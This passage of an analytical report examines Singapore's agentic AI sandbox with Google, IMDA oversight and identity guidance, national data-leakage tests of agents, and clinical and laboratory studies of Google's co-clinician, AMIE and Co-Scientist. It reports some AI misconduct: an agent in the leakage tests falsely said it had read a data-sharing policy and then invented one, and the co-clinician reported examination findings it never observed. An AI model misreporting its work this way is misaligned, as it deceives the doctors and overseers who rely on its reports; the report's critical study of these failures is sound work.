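The recommendations start from the idea that human oversight should match the risk. According to CSA's summary, higher-risk actions may need approval in advance, while lower-risk actions can go ahead and be reviewed afterwards if the outcome can be reversed and people can seek redress. IMDA's framework gives examples of actions that call for approval, including editing sensitive data, making payments and sending communications. By that standard, submitting a benefits application would need approval.

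Dayos, a company based in Singapore, divided its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A government agency could sort its own work similarly, although few public services have as many low-risk requests as an IT helpdesk.

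Reviewers also have to check what they approve. People tend to trust a system that has worked well before, and after fifty correct forms they may stop reading. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take over each decision. These measures are useful but ambiguous, because a reviewer who never overrides the agent might be careless, or the agent might be very good. An agency could find out which by planting mistakes in the forms, as the testers did with the websites.

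This problem is harder in social assistance, because the person who approves the form may be the applicant. Applicants know their own circumstances, but they may not know the scheme's rules or notice that the agent has included too much information. IMDA advises that human overseers should have the expertise to evaluate what the agent does. For many applications, that would favour giving the agent to a social worker.

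The agencies and Google also want to divide responsibility for security among the company that provides the model, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it, according to who is best placed to manage each risk. In the cleaner's case, Google could train the model to resist hostile instructions, the benefits agency could restrict which sites the agent visits, and she could check the form.

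One of the questions Teo raised when announcing the sandbox was who answers for a failure. Dividing up the safeguards doesn't settle this, but under IMDA's framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. That's good for the applicant, who can complain to the agency without working out which software failed. The agency then has to protect itself through its contract with the supplier, which may be difficult if the failure comes from a model it can't inspect.

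Agent identity is the least developed part of the recommendations. Most websites assume that whoever has logged in is a person. If the cleaner logs in and hands over to an agent, the agency's records may show only that she changed her income at 10:42, even if the agent made the change. CSA's summary says that systems for identity, authentication and permissions may need to change before agents can use them reliably at scale.

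IMDA's interim advice is that each agent should have its own verifiable identity and a person or department responsible for it. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Its permissions should be narrow and temporary, and users shouldn't be able to give it access to anything they couldn't access themselves. IMDA concedes that existing systems struggle when an agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to do part of its work.

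### Limits of the design

A four-month trial can reveal problems, but it's too short to show how people will behave once an agent becomes familiar. Reviewers who check carefully in the first few weeks may be careless a year later. Government websites and the models will also change, and attackers will adapt when they know an agency relies on agents.

The agencies tested only Google's technology. Another company's agent might have entered less unnecessary data or followed more stray instructions. The government therefore can't tell from the trial whether these faults are specific to Google's agent or common to computer-use agents, and can't use the results to choose between suppliers.

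Neither CSA's summary nor Fintech News Singapore's account mentions real applicants using the agent to claim assistance, or a comparison group that applied with a social worker's help or without any help. The claim that agents could relieve helplines and reduce follow-up work is plausible but untested in the published findings. A good test would measure how long applications took, how many came back for correction and whether applicants received the help they were entitled to.

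Google also co-wrote the white paper with the three agencies, as MDDI acknowledges in its joint release with the company. As the supplier, Google has an interest in how readers understand its product's failures. CSA's summary recommends open standards for communication between agents and gives Google's Agent2Agent protocol as the example. The protocol may be a good standard, but an independent author would probably have mentioned alternatives.

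The white paper is more than advertising, since it discloses that Google's agent entered unnecessary personal data and strayed to other websites. Google's involvement also gave the agencies early access to the technology. The main problem is that the public accounts give too few figures for anyone else to check the conclusions. An independent team could address much of this by repeating the trial with several suppliers' agents and publishing the figures.

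### Singapore and South Korea's tests of data leakage

A separate set of tests, run outside Google's sandbox, does include counts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, the national body for AI safety testing and research, and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. The Singapore institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the results. The institutes did not disclose the models' names.

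The two institutes had learned from an earlier exercise with other members of an international network of AI testing bodies. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, 2026) covers that wider work on data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity. One difficulty was that the test data looked fake, with addresses such as bob@example.com, and agents tended to assume that the situation wasn't real. For the new tests, the institutes used more realistic names and web addresses, copied how real workplace tools operate and had another AI model play the user.

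The two institutes wrote 11 scenarios, including onboarding a new employee, handling refunds and analysing sales. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, for 660 runs in total. Each task had five to 15 conditions for correctness and safety. A safety condition might be that the agent disclosed no passwords by email. Another AI model graded the runs, and people checked a tenth of them.

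The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent met every condition that the institutes could assess. It leaves out runs that reached the step limit.

| Model and institute | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger, closed weights), Singapore | 58.7% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| Model A, South Korea | 33.6% | 34.5% | 8.2% |
| Model B (larger, open weights), Singapore | 39.1% | 35.5% | 13.6% |
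| Model B, South Korea | 11.5% | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Model C (smaller, open weights), Singapore | 8.2% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Model C, South Korea | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |

In Singapore's tests, the best performer, Model A, completed a task correctly and without any safety failure in about two runs out of five. That is poor for an agent that would handle confidential records. Most of its failures were partial, and it met 84% of the individual safety conditions. But even a partial failure, such as sending a person's medical details to the wrong colleague, can do harm.

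Model A met every condition almost five times as often in the Singapore institute's tests as in the South Korean institute's. The institutes put this down to differences in their test set-ups and in the scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. The Google sandbox tested agents in one government's set-up, and these results suggest that the same model could do much better or worse in another.

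Some of the safety scores are also misleading on their own. In South Korea, Model C met almost 60% of the safety conditions that the institute could assess, about the same as the more capable Model B. But Model C often failed before a leak was possible. If an agent never sends an email, nobody can judge whether it would have included a password. As a result, 82% of Model C's safety conditions did not apply, and its score is based on only 47 conditions.

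In each country, human reviewers disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of the safety assessments they checked, compared with 6% or 7% of the correctness assessments. The judge sometimes marked an agent as failing for looking at sensitive information without passing it on. Some of the reported leaks may therefore not have been leaks, and small differences in the safety figures don't mean much.

The individual failures are more worrying than the averages. One agent was supposed to read a company's data-sharing policy before sending out customer information. When it couldn't open the file, it said it had read the policy, then made one up and followed it. A benefits agent that made up an eligibility rule in the same way could produce an application that looked careful but was wrong.

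These tests help to explain the sandbox's problem with unnecessary data. The institutes gave their agents explicit data guidelines and instructions to follow them, but the agents still leaked data, so telling a benefits agent to enter only what the form requires would probably not be enough. Screenshots are not the whole explanation either, since most of the institutes' scenarios used direct connections to databases, files and email.

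### Singapore's rules and tools for agents

IMDA began publishing guidance on agents before the sandbox's findings came out. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version on 22 January. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, the same day as the white paper. The new version includes a case study of the Google trial and more advice on systems with several agents and on reviewers who trust an agent too much. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't legally bind companies.

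The same month, IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps such as Telegram. OpenClaw became popular partly because it can easily reach a user's files and remember past work. IMDA warns that it has few built-in security controls. The framework recommends keeping it away from devices with sensitive data and using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything. It also recommends enforcing approval rules through the system rather than the prompt, because an agent may bypass or "forget" rules in its prompt.

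eGovAU's *Singapore’s agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026), a post on an Australian blog about digital government, praises this practical detail but finds the framework weak on public value and procurement. Agencies should define the benefit they expect, such as a smaller backlog, and measure whether they get it. The blog also wants government contracts to cover access to an agent's logs, changes to the underlying model and the ability to switch off particular functions quickly. These are fair criticisms of the sandbox as well. Its published findings describe potential savings without measuring any, and an agency that wanted to act on its lessons would have to write most of them into a contract.

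The government is also building tools to supervise its staff's AI agents. The Straits Times' *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* describes a GovTech registry that will track agents' owners and activities. The registry is part of AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools that GovTech intends to give every government employee as a secure digital assistant. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, told the newspaper that the agency also wants customisable rules and a list of approved AI tools. Thian (2026) reports in *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* that the government planned to expand the use of agents later in the year.

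Public officers were experimenting with AI on a large scale well before this. Teo reported in August 2025 that about a third of them regularly used Pair, the government's chatbot, and that they had built around 18,000 bots. Most of these were probably much simpler than a computer-use agent. But if even a small share of officers start building agents that can send emails or change records, managers will need to know who is responsible for each one.

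The registry would put part of IMDA's advice on identity into practice. When an agent misbehaves, GovTech should be able to find its owner and see what it did. A record of ownership won't stop an agent from putting a medical condition in the wrong box, so preventing such errors will depend mostly on the rules and access limits that Goh described. The registry is for public officers' agents, so if the cleaner uses a commercial agent on her own phone to apply for assistance, the government will need another way to recognise it.

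## Clinical studies behind the health projects

Most of the published evidence behind the partnership's health projects comes from simulated consultations, in which actors play the patients. One study tested Google's medical AI in a working clinic in Boston, but no results from Singapore appear to be public. In the two main Singapore projects, which Google described in October 2026, one public healthcare group will evaluate the AI co-clinician and another will use health records to forecast illness.

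### How the AI co-clinician works

The AI co-clinician is a Google DeepMind research programme, not a product. Its central idea is "triadic care", in which an AI agent joins the patient and the doctor. The May release from MDDI and Google describes agents that support patients throughout their care under their physician's clinical authority. For instance, an agent might watch a patient with asthma use her inhaler, correct her technique and report to her doctor, who would decide whether to change her medicine.

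Google DeepMind has tested one version for doctors and another for patients. The doctors' version looks up clinical evidence and checks its citations, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. The patients' version holds a live video consultation. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, describe how it divides the work between two agents:

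1. The Talker watches and listens to the patient, and replies quickly enough to keep the conversation natural.
2. The Clinical Planner follows the conversation in the background, tracking the symptoms, the possible diagnoses and the questions that remain.
3. The Planner sends the Talker guidance, such as to ask about a fever or have the patient raise an arm.
4. The Talker works this into the conversation, and the patient's response gives the Planner new evidence.

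A single agent would have to balance careful reasoning against quick replies. When the researchers removed the Planner, scores fell in every area they measured. The actors found that consultations without it were quicker and left more of the work to in-person doctors.

A text-only medical chatbot receives only what the patient types. Someone who is struggling to breathe may not think to mention it, but the co-clinician could detect it on video. The other main difference from a chatbot that people use by themselves is that Google intends a doctor to stay in charge. Shah and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. They compared the AI running consultations alone with doctors who also worked alone, so their results show how well the AI could substitute for a doctor, a role Google doesn't propose for it.

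### Consultations with actors

The co-clinician's main forerunner is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which Google's researchers first tested through text chat. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared it with primary care doctors on 149 scenarios. Schaekermann and Chen report in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (2026) that AMIE matched or exceeded the doctors in diagnostic accuracy and conversation quality. But doctors rarely diagnose patients by typing, so the format probably favoured the AI. The 2024 paper warns against treating the study as representative of usual practice.

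The researchers then followed simulated patients over three visits in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025). AMIE's treatment recommendations scored 94% for preciseness at the first visit, compared with 67% for those of the 21 doctors. Precise instructions are useful to a patient, but a precise plan can still be wrong. Google reports that AMIE matched the doctors in overall management reasoning.

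*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes another version that came closer to triadic care. The system takes a patient's history and writes a summary for a doctor to review, but may not give individual medical advice. In simulations, it gave the overseeing doctor better notes, diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other doctors did, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026).

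The co-clinician study used video instead of text. Ten resident physicians from two American academic hospitals played the patients in 20 scenarios. They consulted the co-clinician, the version without a Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and one of three primary care doctors, in random order. A second resident repeated half the scenarios, so each of the four groups had 30 consultations. The residents scored each consultation against a checklist for that case.

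| Average score on the case checklists | Doctors | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care) | 91.7% | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| Detecting warning signs of serious illness | 86.7% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Physical examination | 73.2% | 51.5% | 17.8% |

The doctors also led on treatment, by 88.3% to 69.2%. GPT-Realtime was at a disadvantage because it couldn't take in continuous video and had to request still frames.

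The co-clinician beat the doctors in 19 of 140 areas, tied with them in 49 and lost in 72. The Decoder reports that it matched or beat them in 68 areas, which is accurate but flattering because most of those were ties. Shah and colleagues call the AI "statistically non-inferior" in communication, where it scored 75.0% and the doctors 91.7%. With 30 consultations in each group, chance could explain a gap of that size, but this doesn't show the two were equally good.

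Some of the AI's successes would have been impossible in a text chat. It guided a patient through a shoulder test that pointed to a rotator cuff injury, and it had another press on her abdomen while breathing in, which reproduced a classic sign of gallbladder disease. Its mistakes included telling someone to "follow my finger" when it had no finger to show, and failing to ask a depressed patient about self-harm.

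The most worrying failure is "contextual completion", the researchers' term for cases where the AI reported an examination finding it had never observed, because the finding fitted the expected diagnosis. This sometimes happened in the study, and it would be particularly dangerous in triadic care, because a supervising doctor who reads that the patient's abdomen was tender has no reason to doubt it and may act on it. The researchers recommend that future systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred.

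The study's design could have favoured either the AIs or the doctors. The actors didn't know which AI they were talking to, but they knew when they had a doctor, and they did the scoring themselves. The three doctors knew the researchers were assessing them, so they may have been more careful than usual. On the other hand, an actor with medical training is unusually easy to examine by video. All the consultations were in English.

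In August 2026, Nagda, Lee and colleagues published better results from a related system, AMIE (Video), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. AMIE (Video) has a third agent that keeps a list of everything the system has seen and heard. The Talker uses only the last five seconds of video when it replies, so without this list its replies might not account for a cough from the start of the call.

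The researchers used 100 new scenarios, 15 professional actors and ten doctors. A separate panel of 20 doctors rated AMIE as good as or better than the ten doctors at taking histories, making diagnoses, planning treatment and examining patients. The actors preferred the doctors for rapport, even though the doctors had to keep their cameras off.

This is stronger evidence than the May study, mainly because it has more cases and independent graders. It also suggests that the co-clinician's weakness in physical examination may not last long. But the two studies used different scenarios, doctors and underlying models, so comparing their scores doesn't measure the improvement. Nagda and colleagues also left out children, skin complaints and intimate examinations, and AMIE still had trouble with fine anatomical detail and rapid movements.

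### Answering doctors' questions

The tests of the doctors' version are smaller, and fewer details about them are public. According to The Decoder, doctors compared answers to 98 realistic primary care questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. They preferred the co-clinician to an existing clinical AI tool by 67 to 26, and to GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30, with five ties in each comparison.

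The team also looked for harmful errors with an adapted version of NOHARM, a framework that covers both bad advice and missing advice. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in the original NOHARM tests of other AI systems. The co-clinician made a critical error in one of the 98 cases, which is a good result, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

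On 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, the co-clinician scored 73.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 72.7%, a difference of about four questions. Primary care doctors using reference books scored 61.3%. Both AI systems scored well above the doctors, but these results give little reason to choose Google's system over OpenAI's. On open-ended questions, the co-clinician had a larger lead over GPT-5.4, at 95.0% to 90.9%.

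These tests measure the AI's answers, but a hospital also needs to know how doctors use them. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a study by Google and the medical publisher BMJ, found that AI assistance helped primary care doctors write more complete plans. It also found that AI systems had difficulty adapting to updated or international guidance, so a hospital in Singapore should check whether the co-clinician follows local guidelines.

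### Patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinic sent their doctors the transcript and a summary.

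A supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. Supervisors added a remark three times, once to correct AMIE when it had treated a past operation as upcoming, but they never had to stop a chat. This is encouraging, though if none of 100 chats needs stopping, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

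Two patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, a panel of doctors used medical records to establish the final diagnosis eight weeks later. AMIE had included that diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Assessors who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and those of the doctors who saw the patients, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the doctors could examine patients and read their records, while AMIE had only the chat. The doctors had also received AMIE's transcript, so their opinions weren't independent of it.

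The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE, so it can't show that anyone got better faster or avoided a mistake because of it. Doctors who had read the transcript mostly found it helpful, and in 57% of their survey responses they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. But doctors said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read it before the appointment. If this happened in triadic care, the doctor's authority over the AI would be mostly nominal.

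Shah and colleagues also note that real patients rated AMIE's empathy considerably lower than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half felt that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

Google has started to collect stronger evidence in the United States. Schaekermann and Chen announced a nationwide randomised trial with Included Health, a healthcare provider, that will compare AI in virtual care with standard practice. Google Research has since reported that the trial has ethics approval, but no results appear to be out yet. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a separate randomised study in which 13,917 participants discussed their symptoms with prototype agents. The study is useful for comparing ways of conducting an interview, but it did not test treatment under a doctor's supervision.

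### The evaluation at the National University Health System

In May, Google DeepMind was "exploring" a collaboration with Singapore's public health clusters, and by 29 October, when Google held a health summit in Singapore, it had a named partner. *Google to expand AI partnerships with public healthcare groups* (See, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind will work with the National University Health System (NUHS), one of the country's three public healthcare groups, to test the accuracy, safety and usefulness of the co-clinician's responses against "established clinical criteria".

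Press accounts of the announcement don't include the criteria, the number of doctors or cases, a date for the results or a commitment to publish them. The criteria could be national treatment guidelines, the judgement of senior doctors or a harm checklist such as NOHARM, and an AI system might do well on one and badly on another. No result appears to be public as of early December, which is unsurprising after five weeks.

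Now Finance's *【Google】為新加坡醫保系統引入前沿人工智能* reports that the tool will help doctors find medical guidelines and research and answer clinical questions. NUHS therefore seems to be evaluating the doctors' version, not the one that talks to patients by video. If so, the 98 primary care questions and the medication test are more relevant to NUHS than the video studies. That version is also a sensible place to start, because a doctor can reject a bad answer before it affects a patient.

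Local testing is worthwhile even if the American results hold up. Singapore is developing its own medical AI models under an initiative called SIMFONI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026), the consortium behind it argues that most medical AI models are trained on Western patients' data, which limits their accuracy and relevance in Singapore. This argument serves the consortium's interests and isn't a finding about the co-clinician. NUHS could test whether it applies by giving the co-clinician cases that depend on local prescribing rules or involve illnesses more common in Singapore than in Boston.

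### Forecasting illness at the National Healthcare Group

Google Cloud's project with the National Healthcare Group (NHG) aims to prevent illness. Healthcare Today's *Singapore expands partnership with Google* (2026) describes a predictive model and an AI health coach.

The model combines NHG's de-identified population health database with Google's geospatial tools, which collect information by place and time. This information includes climate and environmental data and "search and behavioural signals". The model uses the combined data to forecast the risk of chronic disease and frailty for small groups of residents. A forecast might show that older people in one neighbourhood are becoming frail unusually early.

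The forecasts feed into the coach, which runs on NHG's existing HealthBot and gives residents lifestyle advice. Its first aims are to increase attendance at health screening and to prevent frailty. Anonymised conversations with the coach will then help refine the model.

None of the published accounts gives a figure for how accurate these forecasts are. The coach could also make them less accurate. If it leads more residents of one district to attend screening, doctors there will diagnose more diabetes, and the model may show a decline in the district's health when only screening has increased. NHG would have to account for how many people are screened in each district.

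The model is supposed to work with groups, but NHG's chief executive, Joe Sim, said it would help to "understand the individual residents behind the data" and make interactions personalised. A coach could do this without breaking the de-identification, for instance by combining a neighbourhood forecast with whatever the resident chooses to tell it. The public descriptions don't make clear whether NHG intends this or plans to match the forecasts back to named patients, which would undo the de-identification.

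### What de-identification protects

De-identification makes it harder to tell which patient a record belongs to. A hospital removes names, identity numbers and telephone numbers, and may replace them with a code so that it can still follow one patient over time. It can also make details less exact by turning a date of birth into an age band or an address into a district.

The remaining details can still identify one person. Suppose a neighbourhood has 10,000 residents, including 200 women aged 80 to 84. Four of these women have Parkinson's disease, and one of the four broke her hip in March. A neighbour who knew about the injury could find her record without seeing a name, then read the rest of it.

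Linking datasets makes this easier, because each new dataset adds details that can narrow the search. If someone linked the woman's record to her own searches or movements, very few people would match the combination. Healthcare Today describes Google's data as aggregated and "non-personally identifiable", so everyone in an area would apparently receive the same values for air quality or search trends. This is much safer than linking data about individuals, provided that each area is large enough to include, say, 5,000 people. An average for a single block of flats could still reveal a good deal about its residents.

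The coach's conversations are harder to protect, since people mention names, workplaces and relatives when they talk about their health. In the Boston study, hospital staff removed identifying details from each transcript by hand, and a member of the study team checked the transcripts before anything went to Google. That was feasible for 100 conversations, but a coach for residents of central and northern Singapore would need software to do most of the removal, and the software would sometimes miss a name.

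The public accounts describe NHG's database as de-identified, Google's signals as non-personally identifiable and the coach's conversations as anonymised, but list no other safeguards. They don't specify the minimum size of a group, who can query the combined data or whether Google may keep any of it. They also don't mention a ban on attempts to re-identify people, or a way for residents to opt out. Residents can't check whether NHG and Google have settled these points in a contract.

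The government knows that this could affect whether people accept medical AI. The journalist Joyce Teo (2026) reports in *AI becomes a non-starter in healthcare if there is inherent distrust* that health minister Ong Ye Kung warned in August that distrust would doom AI in healthcare and urged a balanced approach to patient data. Publishing the NHG programme's data rules would be an easy way to earn some trust.

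### The new research hub

Google also announced a Google Research hub in Singapore at the October summit, separate from the Google DeepMind lab that opened in November 2025. Now Finance calls the hub a medical research centre, but Healthcare Today says it will focus on making AI more efficient and developing local scientific talent. The hub will start with a team of research scientists and software engineers and work with the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University. Neither account gives a budget or the number of jobs.

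Google Research will also expand its health work in Singapore, including the use of MedGemma, a family of open medical models, in frontline care. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and adapt it to local needs, so patient records don't have to leave the building. For some tasks, this might protect privacy better than relying on Google's promises about how it handles data in its cloud. But the hospital would have to test and maintain the model itself.

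### A trial that could show a benefit in Singapore

To find out whether the co-clinician helps patients, NUHS would have to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't. Randomly assigning whole clinics would be better than assigning individual patients, because a doctor who learns something from the AI while treating one patient would also use it to treat patients in the comparison group. Doctors in the other clinics should keep their usual reference tools, since that is what they would realistically use without the co-clinician.

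The main outcome should be something that matters to patients, such as harmful medication errors or unplanned hospital admissions within 30 days. Assessors who don't know which clinics used the AI should judge the errors. NUHS should also count tests and costs, because AMIE's plans in Boston were less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors'. The patients should include people who speak mainly Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, and older people who find technology difficult.

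If 2% of patients normally suffered a serious problem and the AI reduced this to 1.5%, such a trial would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole clinics to each group, instead of individual patients, would raise the number further. NUHS could reasonably begin with a small study of accuracy, but that study couldn't show that the AI benefits patients.

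If NUHS later tries the version that talks to patients, it should test triadic care as a whole. Some patients would see a doctor as usual, and others would talk to the AI first and then see a doctor who had its notes. Researchers would need to record how often doctors read and corrected the notes, and whether they caught findings the AI had made up.

NHG's programme needs a different comparison, which NHG could make by randomly assigning neighbourhoods to receive either the coach with its forecasts or ordinary screening reminders. A simple text message might work nearly as well without requiring anyone's search data. Screening attendance would give an early result within months, but to show better health, NHG would have to follow residents for longer and count falls, hospital admissions and cases of advanced disease.

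## Laboratory studies behind the AI tools for scientists

Singapore's scientists are to get access to Google's research tools through Google DeepMind's training and workshops with the NRF, and through A*STAR's planned tools on Google Cloud. A*STAR's staff would use theirs to generate hypotheses and analyse data, mainly in materials and life sciences. The best-studied of these tools is Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses. Some of its suggestions have worked in tests on cells and laboratory-grown tissue, but only after scientists narrowed the question or chose among the candidates.

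### The tools on offer

Gottweis and Natarajan announced the AI co-scientist in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (February 2025). The full study appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, the day before Google and Singapore announced their partnership.

Individual researchers can apply for an experimental version called Hypothesis Generation, though applying doesn't guarantee access, according to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*. Organisations get an enterprise version. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) lists the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories among those previewing it. A*STAR isn't on that list, but MDDI and Google promised it "hypothesis generation capabilities" on Google Cloud in a joint release, which sounds like the enterprise version.

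If so, A*STAR was planning around enterprise tools that Google's *Gemini for Science* described as still in preview that month. The release names Co-Scientist only in connection with the NRF and doesn't make clear whether researchers who attend the training will also get accounts.

### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks ideas

A scientist starts by writing a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as which drugs to consider or what equipment the laboratory has. A supervisor agent then divides the work among six others, all built on Gemini:

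1. The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system explore a wider range.
3. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a peer reviewer would.
4. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates, and picks a winner each time.
5. The Evolution agent refines and combines the highest-ranked hypotheses.
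6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the debates, passes the lessons on to the other agents and writes the final proposal.

The agents work in parallel and repeat these steps many times. Along the way, the scientist can criticise a hypothesis or add a new one.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess players will know. Each hypothesis has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other:

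Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After each debate, the winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number. An unexpected win moves more points than an expected one.

Suppose a scientist asks why a bacterium survives an antibiotic. Hypothesis A, rated 1,240, is that the bacterium pumps the drug out. Hypothesis B, rated 1,200, is that it grows a film the drug can't penetrate. (These numbers are invented, and the example uses a common chess setting in which one debate can change a rating by at most 32 points.) The formula gives A a 56% chance of winning. But the bacterium turns out to survive even when its pumps are disabled, so B wins the debate and takes 18 points from A. A still leads by 1,222 to 1,218. If B wins a rematch, it gains another 16 points and leads by 1,234 to 1,206. The Evolution agent would then be more likely to build on B.

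A hypothesis with a high rating tends to win debates judged by a language model, but it may still be false. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the agents were tested separately, letting the Reflection agent search for evidence prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. The debate format also made the Ranking agent less likely to favour a hypothesis because of the order in which it appeared.

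Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and found that the ratings of its hypotheses kept rising the longer it ran. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, its hypotheses were eventually rated above the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals. But the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, so this mostly shows that the system gets better at producing hypotheses that score well there.

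The researchers also asked the experts to rank four AI systems' answers on 11 of the goals, from best (1) to worst (4), without telling them which system had written each. Co-Scientist came first overall with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would average. The other systems were models from around the start of 2025, such as OpenAI's o1, and Co-Scientist itself then ran on Gemini 2.0. Singapore's scientists would presumably get something newer, so these scores are a poor guide to how well their tools will perform.

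### What happened in the laboratory

The laboratory results are better evidence, because how persuasive a hypothesis sounds doesn't affect how cells respond. The table lists the main tests and how much people had decided beforehand.

| Problem | What people decided first | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | Supplied a list of 2,300 approved drugs; picked five from the system's top 30 suggestions | Five drugs on leukaemia cells | Three inhibited the cells |
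| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for that use | Picked three of the system's suggestions | Three drugs on leukaemia cells | One inhibited the cells |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | Asked for drugs that work better together | Seven combinations on two types of leukaemia cell | Mostly reinforced each other in one type; mixed in the other |
| Liver fibrosis (scarring) | Limited the question to chemical changes that switch genes on or off; picked three hypotheses | Drugs against three targets, on laboratory-grown liver tissue | Drugs against two targets reduced scarring |
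| Gene transfer between bacteria | Chose a question they had already answered | No new experiment; compared the answer with unpublished results | The top hypothesis matched |

Of the three drugs without earlier evidence, only KIRA6 succeeded, and it gave the most striking leukaemia result. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the non-leukaemia control cells needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that this 18-fold gap could make it possible to attack the cancer while sparing healthy cells. The results for the other three types of leukaemia cell were much less encouraging. One needed 144 nanomolar, only slightly less than the control, and the other two needed 870 and 1,750. KIRA6 would harm the control cells before it reached a dose high enough to work on those two.

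Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was effective at just 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia types. But doctors had already tried it on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, with limited success. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the illness, which cell experiments can't test. The researchers describe their experiments as a viability check that can't replace animal studies and clinical trials.

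Unlike the leukaemia tests, the liver study compared Co-Scientist's choices with a human's. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how changes in gene regulation contribute to scarring and which targets to test. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work with Guan, read the literature and picked two other targets. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded, while drugs against both of Peltz's failed. With only five targets, this difference could easily be luck, and it is weak evidence about whether the system chooses better than a scientist does.

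The most successful drug was vorinostat, a cancer treatment. It reversed 91% of the changes that a scar-inducing protein caused in how the tissue's DNA was packed. This figure does not measure how much the drug reduced scarring. The researchers added each drug at the same time as the protein, so they tested whether it prevents scars, but many patients would need a drug that treats existing ones. The tissue also lacked immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease.

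The gene-transfer test was different because scientists already knew the answer. Some pieces of bacterial DNA build a protein shell and travel between bacteria, carrying antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London had found that the same pieces reach many species because their shells pick up tails from different viruses, which let them enter different bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team explained that it had deliberately set a question it had already worked on for years. This was a fair test of reasoning, but the scientists also knew that the question was answerable and worth asking, and establishing that is often the hardest part of research.

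Newer work comes closer to A*STAR's interest in materials. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor that grows thin films from gases. The system designed a safe recipe for an MXene, a material made of sheets a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the target, which is promising, but the team hadn't confirmed its atomic structure, so it's unclear whether the recipe made the intended material.

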